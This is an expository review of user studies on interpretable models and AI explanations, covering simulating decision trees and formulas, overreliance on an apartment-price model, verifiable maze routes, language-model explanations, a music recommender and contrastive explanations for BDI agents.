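Both teams analysed only people who had passed a short practice test. That left 452 of the 600 participants in 2018 (75%) and 367 of the 900 in 2019 (41%). To pass in 2019, people had to answer three questions correctly, one of each type, and they got a second set if they failed the first.

Some of those who failed were rushing to collect the payment, but Lage and colleagues also say the tasks were likely hard for laypeople because such models are designed for experts. It isn't possible to tell from the experiments who didn't try and who couldn't do the tasks. The experiments show that people who can already use a rule set of this kind can also use one with ten lines if they take their time, but not what share of the public can use such rule sets at all. More than 60% of the people in the 2019 analysis had a university degree.

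### Comparing trees with arithmetic

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) compares three kinds of model in a study of 1,000 online participants. Its example is a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score from a model. The lawyer may want to check that the score is correct, and to argue about how it would change if a fact about the client were slightly different.

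Participants first ran a model on one input and answered "yes" or "no", then did the same for a slightly changed input. The inputs were numbers labelled with letters, such as a = −85 and b = −17, so nobody could use outside knowledge.

The decision tree was an ordinary diagram. For logistic regression, participants got a worksheet:

1. Multiply each input by the number printed next to it.
2. Add up the results.
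3. Add a constant to get the total.
4. Calculate 1/(1 + 2.7^−total), for example by typing it into Google's search bar.
5. If the result is at least 0.5, answer "yes".

This is the full decision trace of a scoring formula with blanks to fill in. The JPMorgan researchers who struggled to predict changes in probability had seen only the coefficients. Here, participants also got the logistic function and could use a calculator. (For a yes-or-no answer they could have skipped step 4 and checked whether the total was above zero.)

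The worksheets for the neural network were of the same kind, repeated for each unit. Even with two inputs, one of these worksheets has 18 multiplications, while logistic regression would need two.

| Correct answers | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Changed input | 77% | 62% | 54% |

Each percentage is based on 930 answers. Slack and colleagues chose inputs for which "yes" and "no" were equally common, so guessing would give 50%. If everyone who couldn't run the model guessed, only about 54% of people ran the tree correctly, compared with 27% for logistic regression and 20% for the neural network. This is a rough estimate, because some people will have tried and made a mistake. But it suggests that even when every step of a model's calculation is visible, most readers may be unable to follow it.

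With the tree, changing the input didn't make the task harder, whereas "what if" questions about aliens were much harder than simulation. But the questions differed. Slack and colleagues asked only for the new prediction, which a reader can get by going through the tree again. The alien question was whether the answer had changed, so participants needed to know both the old and new results. For the arithmetic models, Slack and colleagues showed participants their earlier calculations but gave them no blanks for new ones.

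In some cases a reader could find the answer without new calculations. In one network question, the value of *a* changes from −85 to −89. The network replaces negative totals with zero, and all three totals in its second layer are already below zero. Lowering *a* leaves one of them unchanged and reduces the other two, so all three still become zero and the answer stays "no". To see this, a person has to understand how the parts of the network interact, which isn't necessary for filling in a worksheet.

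### Counting the operations

Slack and colleagues wanted a single measure of effort that would work for any model, so they counted the operations a computer performs for one input. In a decision tree, each test takes three operations: checking whether the path has ended, looking up the input's value, and comparing it with the threshold. The leaf takes two more. Within the same tree, an input that goes through five tests therefore needs 17 operations, and one that goes through ten needs 32.

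As the count rose, participants took longer and made more mistakes, and they could no longer run the largest neural networks. A high count is therefore a sign that a trace may be too long.

It is less clear that the number of operations makes a model hard. Models with more operations also had more multiplication, and multiplying −218 by 0.2 is more work for most people than checking whether −218 is below −70. A person reading a diagram can also see whether a box is the end of a path, without a separate check. A trace of twenty comparisons might well be easier than one of ten multiplications, so a better measure would give different operations different weights.

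### Tables, trees and the depth of the answer

The layout of the same steps can also make them easier or harder to follow. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared three formats using business students who had no experience with any of them. The students classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. The researchers measured their accuracy, speed and confidence.

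Decision tables did best. As a decision table, the email tree looks like this:

| Length | Thread | Author | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| long | any | any | skips |
| short | new | any | reads |
| short | follow-up | known | reads |
| short | follow-up | unknown | skips |

Every email matches exactly one row, and that row contains the email's whole trace. The reader finds the row by going down the columns, without tracing branches or wondering whether another rule also applies. But a table has to repeat conditions that a tree states once ("short" appears three times here), so this advantage may shrink as models grow.

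In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) studied only trees. They put 98 questions to 69 people, some new to data analysis and some experts. They varied the number of leaves (from 3 to 11), the number of branches at each test, and how deep in the tree a person had to go to answer the question. The depth required mattered most.

Lipton distinguished the size of a model from the length of one run through it, and this result suggests that the length of the run matters more to someone asking about one case. The result also gives a practical reason to care about redundant tests, which lengthen the path to the answer. However, the trees were small, and people might have trouble finding the right path on the page in a tree with a thousand leaves.

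### A test with graduate students

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, tested a larger tree. They wanted to explain a random forest that classified patients as being at high or low risk of diabetes. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees and is too big to read. They generated artificial patients, recorded the forest's prediction for each, and built a single 31-node tree that imitated those predictions. The tree is therefore a post-hoc explanation of the forest, although people can follow it like any other tree.

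The participants, 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning, answered five questions about the tree and five similar ones about a shorter rule list. They could skip a question if they had no answer after a minute or two. One question was whether otherwise healthy patients over 50 who take no medication are at high risk according to the tree. Another was which patients a stop-smoking programme should target. To answer that, a student had to find the test for smoking and work out which patients reach it.

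The students were significantly more accurate with the tree, even though it was much larger. The biggest problem with the rule list was its order. One question required them to see that only the first three lines mattered for patients who take arthritis medication, and 65% got it right, compared with 91% for the corresponding question about the tree. About a third of a technically trained group failed on a fairly short list, which is some direct evidence for the concern in *No silver bullet* about how the rules in a list interact. But most of the students succeeded, so the task isn't beyond people in general.

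These students are a poor guide to how patients or loan applicants would do, because they knew how to program, which helps with if-then rules, and had probably seen many decision trees before. If a third of them misread a list, we should expect more mistakes from people who have never seen such a list.

Xuan and colleagues' more recent results fit this expectation, since their mostly untrained participants struggled with a small tree or equation. But the questions were about how the model uses its features, and participants might have done better if they had only had to work through one case.

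### Following a wrong prediction

Narayanan and colleagues chose verification over error detection because it is easier to test fairly, since nobody has to know anything about the subject.

Because of the same choice, the experiments can't show whether people would notice a wrong prediction. If a rule recommends fruit and grains to an alien who can't digest fruit, the participant has no way to know that the recommendation is wrong. The numbers in Slack and colleagues' experiment also had no meaning outside the model.

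Bastani and colleagues came closer in another part of their study, which used a program that balances a pole on a moving cart. They told the students that, in theory, the program's action shouldn't depend on where the cart is, and asked whether the tree met this requirement. The tree did not, and most students answered correctly. The students could find a flaw in the model, but the researchers had already told them what a good model should do.

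Nobody gave the students such a standard for diabetes. For patients over 50 with high cholesterol, one part of the tree predicted low risk if they had any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A student could get every question right by following that path. The researchers showed the tree to a physician, who knew of no link between these conditions and diabetes. The physician suggested that the diagnoses were a sign that the patient had recently seen a doctor, who may have advised them on lowering their risk. In the data, patients in this group who had not seen a doctor had a higher risk than those who had seen one once. If a clinic had used the forest to decide who no longer needed preventive care, it would have withdrawn that care from some patients who were benefiting from it.

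## Apartment prices and mazes: does seeing the computation help people catch errors?

Participants who worked through rules about aliens had no way to notice a wrong prediction. Testing error detection requires a subject that participants know something about and a model whose mistakes researchers can anticipate. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used apartment prices in four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. In three of the four, people who could see the model's formula were worse at correcting a large mistake than people who couldn't.

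### A formula for apartment prices

The model was a linear formula based on apartments sold on New York's Upper West Side between 2013 and 2015:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

For a two-bathroom apartment of 1,240 square feet, this gives $700,000 + $1,240,000 − $260,000 = $1,680,000. The apartment sold for about $1.7 million. A second version kept these numbers, added six features such as the number of bedrooms and the distance from the subway, and was about as accurate as the first.

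In the first experiment, the researchers randomly divided 1,250 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk into five groups of about 250. Four groups had help from a model that used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its formula or got it as a black box. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. For every apartment but one, the model's price, rounded to the nearest $100,000, was the same in all four groups, so differences between those groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

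Participants practised on ten apartments. For each, they saw the model's price, guessed what the apartment had sold for, and then learned the true price. After that came twelve new apartments, with three steps for each:

1. Guess what price the model will give.
2. See the model's price and rate how likely it is to be right.
3. Guess what the apartment actually sold for.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the last two apartments to make the model err. They could see from the formula that it would overprice an apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms. One was a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The two-feature formula gives $1,190,000, but the apartment sold for $649,000. The other was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, for which the formula gives $1,516,000. The invented apartment has no true price, but the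 real one's sale price suggests that this figure is far too high. These two apartments came last because people trust a model less once they have seen it make a mistake.

### What changed when people saw the formula

Seeing the two-feature formula helped people simulate the model. In step 1, their guesses were closer to the model's price than any other group's. People who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, behind even those who saw no formula.

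On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better to copy its price. But people who saw the two-feature formula strayed from that price as much as people who used the eight-feature black box. Those who saw the formula said they were slightly more confident in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment.

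People who saw the model's formula stayed closer to its inflated price for the apartment with three bathrooms than people who were given a black box did. Both groups did worse than the group without a model, which guessed lower.

The evidence from the real apartment with two bathrooms is harder to interpret. In the first experiment, seeing the formula had no significant effect on how far people moved from the model's price, yet Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report that it made their guesses clearly less accurate. These results don't fit together well, because any guess between the true price and the model's price gets closer to the true price as it moves away from the model's. The evidence is clearer that people without a model priced this apartment more accurately than people with one.

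The table shows how seeing the formula affected guesses for the one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment in all four experiments.

| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers changed | Effect of seeing the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,250 | | Guesses stayed closer to the model's price |
| Second | 750 | Divided prices by ten, to match typical US prices | Guesses stayed closer to the model's price |
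| Third | 1,000 | Asked for people's own prices before mentioning a model | No significant difference |
| Fourth | 800 | Dropped step 1 and warned some people about odd apartments | Guesses stayed closer to the model's price, but only without the warning |

The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's price after seeing it. If u₁ is a person's first guess, u₂ the final guess and m the model's price, the weight of advice is |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|. Someone who starts at $700,000, sees $1,500,000 and ends at $900,000 has a weight of 0.25. Again, the weight of advice did not differ significantly between the two-feature formula and the eight-feature black box. Labelling the black box as a human expert made no significant difference either.

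### Did the formula overwhelm people?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people didn't notice the odd layout because the numbers in the formula took up too much of their attention, an effect known as information overload.

They also suspect anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their next estimate towards it. In the first two experiments, people gave their final price while looking at their own guess of the model's price from step 1. People with the two-feature formula had guessed the model's price well, so on the odd apartments they were looking at a number that was much too high. People with a black box had wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so their guesses were lower. In the third experiment, people looked at their own earlier estimate of the apartment's price instead, and the harm from the formula disappeared.

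The fourth experiment was designed to separate the two. It used only the two-feature model and left out step 1, which removed that anchor. Half of the participants also saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, which asked them to take this into account. Two apartments were unusual in this way, the one from before and an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

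Without the warning, people who saw the formula were again closer to the model's price for both apartments, so anchoring on the guess from step 1 can't be the whole explanation. The warning moved people further from the model's price, and seeing the formula made no significant difference among those who got it.

This is good evidence that people who saw the formula had failed to notice the layout or to give it enough weight. It is weaker evidence for overload, because the warning would have helped whatever the cause. The formula may instead have drawn attention to bathrooms and floor space rather than bedrooms, or persuaded people that a third bathroom really is worth $350,000. A pilot study gives some support for this last explanation. Participants with the two-feature formula began to make first guesses close to the model's price before seeing that price, apparently because they had learned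 how much the formula adds for a bathroom.

The two-feature formula also contains only three numbers, which doesn't seem overwhelming. If the amount of information were the problem, the eight-feature formula should have done much more harm. But in the first three experiments, the effect of seeing the formula on guesses for the three-bathroom apartment did not differ significantly between the two versions, although it came close in the first (p = 0.07). Overload fits the results for ordinary apartments better than those for the three-bathroom one. For ordinary apartments, people with the eight-feature formula did worst at simulating the model, following it and estimating the true price, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Researchers could test overload directly by showing people with a black box an equal amount of irrelevant numbers.

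Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that systems should warn users about unusual cases, ask users for their own estimate first, or hide the formula until users request it. In the experiment, the researchers knew which apartments were unusual. A real system would need another program to find unusual cases, and that program would miss some.

The researchers designed the traps by reading the formula, so it can help someone looking for a model's weaknesses, even if it doesn't help a person pricing one apartment. The participants were laypeople working with one kind of model, and other users might do better.

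### Mazes where a route shows the answer

Overreliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) also counts handing an AI system decisions that it shouldn't make as overreliance. Overreliance is hard to count when people estimate prices, because they can move their estimate part of the way towards the model's. It is easier to count with multiple-choice questions, where people either accept a wrong answer or don't.

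*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the benefit, though not always consciously. If checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the answer without checking. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

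They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits, only one of which could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In pilot studies, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time, so they had no strong reason to defer to it. There were three sizes of maze: 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw an explanation:

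- A highlighted route from the start to the suggested exit.
- The same route in words, such as "left, up, right, up".

When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. Participants practised with feedback, then solved either thirty small and medium mazes or fifteen large ones, without feedback.

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 participants in total. Judging by their size, the reported estimates appear to be differences in log-odds. The table converts them into the factor by which the odds of accepting a wrong exit fell.

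| Change | Maze | Odds of accepting a wrong exit divided by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a highlighted route | 10 × 10 | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| Adding a highlighted route | 25 × 25 | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| Adding a highlighted route | 50 × 50 | 5.7 | 2.4 to 15.8 |
| Highlighting the route instead of writing it out | 25 × 25 | 5.1 | 1.7 to 16.1 |
| Highlighting the route instead of writing it out | 50 × 50 | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13.1 |
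| Paying 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent | 50 × 50 | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.3 |

In the large mazes, the highlighted route clearly helped people catch wrong suggestions. If half of the wrong suggestions had fooled people without it, cutting the odds by a factor of 5.7 would bring that down to about 15%. The benefit appeared again in the study that varied the payment. People's answers in large mazes were also more accurate with the route than with the suggestion alone.

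Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that the route would help in medium mazes and make no difference in small ones. It didn't clearly help in medium mazes, though the interval is wide enough to include a large benefit. They count the lack of a difference in small mazes as support for their theory, but the interval there is even wider. The small mazes were so easy that people probably accepted few wrong exits with or without the route, which left few errors to compare.

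The written route listed all the same steps as the highlighted one, but people who got it did no better than people who saw only the suggestion. Checking it took too much effort, because they had to follow the words through the maze one square at a time.

Two other versions made mistakes easier to spot. One stopped the highlighted route where it hit a wall, and the other coloured the route blue from that point on. Nobody who saw the blue version accepted a wrong exit, but only 15 people saw it, with about three wrong suggestions each. The researchers found no difference in overreliance between the version that stopped at the wall and the full one. They could easily have missed a difference, because only 16 people saw the version that stopped at the wall.

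Another study measured how much 76 participants valued the explanations. They repeatedly chose between doing a maze with only the suggestion for 100 credits and doing one with an explanation for fewer. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one. Participants gave up more credits for the more useful explanations, but people's answers in the surveys about which explanations they trusted didn't match usefulness in this way.

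### Fok and Weld's argument

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. By "verify" they mean finding out whether the answer is correct, not just whether it follows from the model's steps. They think this matters more for a single decision than whether the explanation is faithful.

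They are interested in complementary performance, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. Suppose there are 1,000 possible labels for a photo, and a person picks the right one 80% of the time and an AI only 10%. If the explanation lets the person see immediately whether the AI is right, they can accept its correct answers and label the other photos alone. Together they are right 10% + 90% × 80% = 82% of the time, so even a very poor AI adds something. Without a way to check, the person can only ignore the AI or accept answers that are mostly wrong.

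Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, where finding a solution may take an enormous amount of work but checking one is quick. People face a similar gap with mazes, though computers solve them easily. A person may hit many dead ends before finding a route, but can check a highlighted one by following it once.

They sorted 29 tests from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In the five where they judged that it did, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in three of the other 24, but in those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

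The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves and presumably knew the results. The argument would be circular if researchers called an explanation checkable only after it had helped. A better test would measure in advance how long people take to check an answer with the explanation and to solve the problem without it. The maze study is also one of the five successes, but Vasconcelos and colleagues report a gain in accuracy only in large mazes and only over the suggestion alone, which isn't quite the same as beating both the person and the AI.

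Explanations of the same type can differ in whether they help people check an answer. Both of Fok and Weld's main examples highlight text. Readers can confirm that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm from a highlighted sentence in a trusted source that says so. But they can't tell whether a film review is positive from highlighted praise for the special effects, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

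Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can sometimes help by exposing a serious flaw, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. But they argue that this seldom improves decisions, for two reasons. A wrong answer often comes with a plausible reason, so the explanation doesn't reveal the error. An answer can also be right even when the reason is bad, so a person who rejects the reason still has to solve the problem.

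### Checking a price and checking a route

For the three-bathroom apartment, the full decision trace is:

1. Three bathrooms at $350,000 each make $1,050,000.
2. Add $726,000 for 726 square feet.
3. Subtract $260,000, which leaves $1,516,000.

The trace is faithful and has additive completeness, and anyone with a calculator can confirm it. The price is still wrong, because the formula adds the same amount for a third bathroom regardless of how many bedrooms the apartment has. Checking the arithmetic won't reveal this error, so a reader needs some knowledge of apartments, or the prices of similar ones, to notice it.

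The maze route is different because it is evidence about the maze itself. If it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the exit is correct. It doesn't matter how the AI found the route, and this experiment had no real AI whose computation the route could describe. A route that crosses a wall, however, doesn't prove that the exit is unreachable, because another route might exist, so the person still has to solve the maze.

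Small changes to the question can remove this advantage. Suppose three exits are reachable and the task is to find the nearest. Fok and Weld predict that showing a route to one exit would hardly help, because the person would still have to find the other two routes to compare them. Showing all three routes should help. They haven't tested this prediction, but it is testable.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, reach a similar conclusion. They distinguish knowing what a model will predict, knowing the right answer, and knowing when the model is wrong. They argue that an explanation taken from the model can help people with the first, but can't help with the other two unless people bring some knowledge of the subject. People shown the two-feature apartment formula did get better at predicting the model's price. They probably also knew that few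 one-bedroom apartments have three bathrooms, but seeing the formula didn't lead them to use that knowledge. In Chen and colleagues' own experiments, people agreed with a model more often when its explanation matched their intuitions, as "more bathrooms, higher price" does.

The verifiability argument explains why the formula didn't help people correct the price, but not why it made them worse at it. That must have another cause, such as the formula distracting people or making the price more convincing.

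A checkable explanation is not always enough, either. The written maze routes were in principle as checkable as the highlighted ones, but they did not help people. Fok and Weld allow for this because they include presentation and effort in how easy an answer is to verify.

The apartment warning is harder to reconcile with the argument. It gave no information about the right price, so people couldn't use it to check the model's answer, but they still corrected the model more. A reason to doubt an answer can evidently be useful even without a way to check it. The warning wasn't an explanation of the model's prediction, but a designer who wants people to catch errors has no reason to care about that distinction.

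### Other tests of the argument

An earlier experiment that isn't in Fok and Weld's table fits their argument. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 people to guess the ages of people in photos. Participants' guesses were off by an average of 10.0 years without help and 8.4 years with a model's prediction. When they also saw a saliency map, the average error was 8.0 years, and with a random map that mostly highlighted the background, it was 8.7 years. None of the maps significantly changed accuracy or trust compared with the prediction alone. A map of important pixels gives a person little to check an age against. People rated even the random maps 4.7 out of 7 for being clear and reasonable, so many of them would probably not have noticed a bad explanation.

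In more recent tests, the AI is usually a language model that writes its explanations in ordinary sentences. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared such explanations with the evidence itself. Participants checked facts that an AI tool had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the facts were wrong, because the researchers had planted plausible errors. Each participant had one of three aids:

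- The full article.
- The three paragraphs that best matched the answer, chosen by a search program.
- A language model's explanation of why the answer was right.

The paragraphs and the explanations both saved time compared with the full article. People with the paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as people with the full article, but people with the explanations caught fewer errors. On this task, people got more help from the paragraphs, which don't describe what the AI did, than from the explanations. There was also some preliminary evidence that the explanations did more harm when the answers were complex, and Irons and colleagues suggest that the full article may work better in those cases.

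The researchers had instructed the language model to justify each answer, so this is mainly evidence about one-sided explanations. Sometimes the model instead generated an argument that a wrong answer was wrong. Irons and colleagues kept those cases, which probably made the explanations less misleading overall.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large 2025 experiment with similar results. Explanations made people rely more on answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or contradictions within an explanation.

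However, evidence only helps people who examine it. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which even experts on knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts) could place too much trust in a language model's wrong answers when the answers came with helpful-looking diagrams. People may treat the presence of evidence as a sign that someone has already checked it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who used the evidence more reported relying on the AI less, while those who used its explanations more reported relying on it more. These links were fairly weak, and they don't establish that evidence makes people sceptical, since sceptical people may be more likely to look for evidence.

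Making the same reasoning easier to check seems to help people find errors. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 people looked for errors in a language model's solutions to maths problems. They detected 73.5% of errors when the steps were ordinary text and between 80.6% and 85.6% with three interactive layouts, the best of which was a graph. Checking the steps of a maths solution can reveal a wrong answer, unlike checking the trace of an apartment price, because a maths answer is right if the problem is set up properly and every step is valid.

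*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that people followed an AI's advice more often when they also got more detailed advice and written explanations, but they got no better at telling good advice from bad. The experiment measured appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. This rose from 61.8% with basic advice to 66.9% with the additions because the advice was usually right. The increase therefore only seems to contradict the argument.

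Overall, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they introduced about twice as many errors as they fixed. If the groups were of similar size, these figures imply that the AI was right about 75% of the time. Someone who always accepted its advice would therefore have done better than the group with the most help. Explanations improved decisions here without helping people check the AI's advice, which counts against the simplest version of Fok and Weld's claim. The result is consistent with their claim about complementary performance, because people still did worse than the AI alone.

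The result also shows a problem with judging reliance by outcomes. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether accepting the advice was a sensible policy given what the person knew. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60% of the time, an unsure person should accept the AI's answer, even in the rare case where it is wrong. By that standard, many participants who overrode wrong advice were lucky rather than careful. The standard also counts against adjusting the model's prices for ordinary apartments, which made people less accurate.

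*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a more direct measure, a score for how well an explanation helps people separate right answers from wrong ones. It finds that improving this score requires subject-specific information from outside the model. For the one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, that could be a list of what other one-bedroom apartments nearby had sold for. The list would show none of the model's calculation, but a buyer could use it to see that $1.5 million was too much.

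## Telling everything or telling part: a music recommender, two robots and a credit ruling

People use explanations for more than catching errors. Someone who keeps getting poor song recommendations may want to learn how the recommender works so that they can improve it, and someone refused a loan may want to challenge the decision. Two experiments on how much to tell such people seem to contradict each other, because one favoured longer explanations and the other shorter ones. For credit decisions, a legal ruling already addresses how much applicants must be told.

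### Soundness and completeness

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, gave people explanations of a music recommender and varied their soundness and completeness, terms borrowed from formal logic. Soundness is how truthful each part of the explanation is about the system, so a fully sound explanation is faithful. Completeness is how much of the system the explanation describes. The analyst's guess that the email user reads short emails and skips long ones is unsound, because the tree doesn't work that way. "The tree tests the length first" is sound but incomplete.

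The recommender worked in two stages:

1. The participant named five artists. A program searched the records of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 whose listening was most similar, and picked 20 other artists whom they often played.
2. The program took the 25 most popular songs by each of those artists. A set of 100 decision trees voted on each song, using features such as tempo, loudness and danceability. The eight songs with the most confident votes became the playlist.

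The 17 participants were aged 19 to 34 and had no background in computer science. They listened to their playlists with the explanations on paper in front of them, and after each song a researcher asked why they thought the system had recommended it. Everyone got a full list of the song features that the system could use. The rest depended on the group:

| Soundness | Completeness | People | Reason given for each song | Similar listeners shown | Flowchart of the whole method |
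|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 4 | A sample of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes |
| Medium | Medium | 5 | One tree that imitated the 100 | 10 | No |
| High | Low | 4 | A sample of the 100 trees | 5 | No |
| Low | High | 4 | A single test that imitated the 100 trees | 15 | Yes |

All groups except the one with low completeness also saw how confident the system was, but only two people ever mentioned it.

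Even the fullest version was far from a decision trace, because it left out most of the calculation. The sheet for one song reported that 93 of the 100 trees had predicted that the participant would like it, and showed four of the trees. "High completeness" here means a broad description of the system.

### What the participants learned

Kulesza and colleagues scored each participant's understanding by counting correct statements about the recommender, subtracting incorrect ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10. The statements came from what participants said after each song and wrote in a questionnaire at the end. Participants gained credit for naming a feature the system used, describing its search for similar listeners, or saying that a combination of features led to the recommendation. Naming a feature the system didn't have counted as a mistake, as did describing its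 reasoning as a single path through one decision tree.

That last rule put some groups at a disadvantage. The medium-soundness group saw one tree and the low-soundness group saw one test, so people in them could lose credit for repeating what was on their sheets. The rule fairly measures whether people understood the real system, but it builds part of the benefit of soundness into the scoring.

The group with high soundness and high completeness had three of the four best scores, including the highest, 8.4. The group with low soundness and high completeness had the second-highest average. Most of the medium group scored near the bottom, as did the group with high soundness and low completeness. The researchers had expected the medium group to do best and the group with high soundness and high completeness to struggle with so much information.

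The two groups with high completeness therefore did best, which is the main reason Kulesza and colleagues favour completeness. These participants also named more features correctly (5.5 per person, compared with 4.3 in the other groups) and fewer incorrectly (4.6 compared with 6.3), and were more positive about whether the explanations were worth the effort. Kulesza and colleagues recommend explanations that are both sound and complete, but suggest giving up some soundness and keeping the completeness if users find these too much work.

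The evidence for that order of priority is weak. No group had low soundness and low completeness, so everyone given a low-soundness explanation also had the flowchart. Kulesza and colleagues report that fewer people understood how the system chose artists as soundness increased, and suggest that the complicated song sheets drew attention away from the flowchart. People given high-soundness explanations looked at the flowchart 0.8 times on average, compared with 1.4 times for people given low-soundness ones. But half of the high-soundness group never received a flowchart. If the average includes them, those who had one looked at it about 1.6 times, slightly more often than the low-soundness group.

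It is fairer to compare groups that differ in only one property. When soundness was high, the group with more complete explanations had the best scores, while the group with less complete ones had some of the worst. When completeness was high, the group with sounder explanations also had a higher average score. Both properties seem to have helped, but each of these groups had only four people, so either difference could be luck.

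Unsound explanations also received the three lowest ratings for accuracy and completeness. One person who gave such a rating couldn't understand why the sheet kept returning to loudness and left out everything else. That person was right to be suspicious, since the real system used many features.

Participants often didn't notice what the recommender ignored, even though they all had the full list of features it used. At some point, every participant in every group assumed that it used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice. One person had already read the list several times when she asked whether the system considered lyrics, and she had to read it again before deciding that it probably didn't.

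### Miller's account of everyday explanation

The explanations people give each other are usually much shorter than these sheets. Tim Miller's 2019 review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* brings together research on them from philosophy, psychology and other social sciences, and describes them as contrastive. Someone who asks why one thing happened (the fact) usually wants to know why it happened instead of another (the foil), though they often don't say what the foil is.

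Miller also describes everyday explanation as selective. Any event has many causes, and people mention one or two, often the unusual ones. After a house fire, they mention the faulty wiring but not the oxygen in the air. Their choice also depends on the listener, because explaining is part of a conversation and people don't need to be told what they already know.

Suppose a stranger's short follow-up email goes unread, and the stranger asks why a colleague's short follow-up was read. A contrastive explanation is "the user knows your colleague", which omits what the two emails have in common. This is shorter than the sufficient reason for the prediction, which is that the email is a follow-up from an unknown author. It is also weaker, because an unknown author doesn't guarantee "skips". The tree predicts "reads" for a stranger's short email in a new thread. If the stranger had sent such an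 email last week and asked why that one was read, the answer would be that the unread one is a follow-up. The explanation changes with the foil, even though the prediction and the trace are the same in both cases.

### Six reasons for a coffee, or two

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, turned this idea into a procedure for belief-desire-intention (BDI) software agents. A BDI agent has a tree of goals with different ways to achieve each one, and chooses between them according to what it believes and prefers. Its programmers write the tree, so another program can read the reasons for an action directly from it.

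In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee and has three options:

- Coffee from the kitchen is free but poor, and the agent needs a staff card, either its own or a colleague's.
- Coffee from Ann's office is free and decent, but Ann has to be there.
- Coffee from the shop is good, but it costs money.

Ann is out, the agent has money, and both its own card and a colleague's are available. The agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and makes coffee there. If someone asks why it got its own card, the full explanation has six factors:

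1. It wants kitchen coffee.
2. It has its own card.
3. A staff card is available.
4. Ann is not in her office.
5. It prefers using its own card to using a colleague's.
6. It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the question is why the agent got its own card instead of a colleague's, only the second and fifth factors remain. The procedure finds the last choice that leads to both the fact and the foil, which here is the choice of card. It keeps the factors that affect this choice and drops those that affect only earlier ones. The agent's preference for kitchen coffee is the same whichever card it uses, and Ann's absence mattered only to the choice of where to go.

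How much this shortens the explanation depends on the foil. For the question "Why did you get your own card instead of going to the shop?", the same rules keep all six factors, because the routes to the kitchen and the shop separate at the first choice. All six also stay if the person only asks "Why did you get your own card?" without stating a foil, because the procedure then keeps any factor relevant to at least one possible foil, including the shop.

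Winikoff also measured the saving on 1,000 randomly generated trees. The typical contrastive explanation stopped getting longer once the full explanation had more than about ten factors, so the saving grew with the length of the full explanation.

### The pancake robot and the rescue drone

Winikoff then tested the explanations in an online survey, which described a robot that makes pancakes and a drone that helps search-and-rescue teams, with three scenarios for each. Winikoff randomly assigned participants to see full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. The analysis included 104 of the 161 respondents, after excluding those who failed an attention check or answered the trust questions inconsistently.

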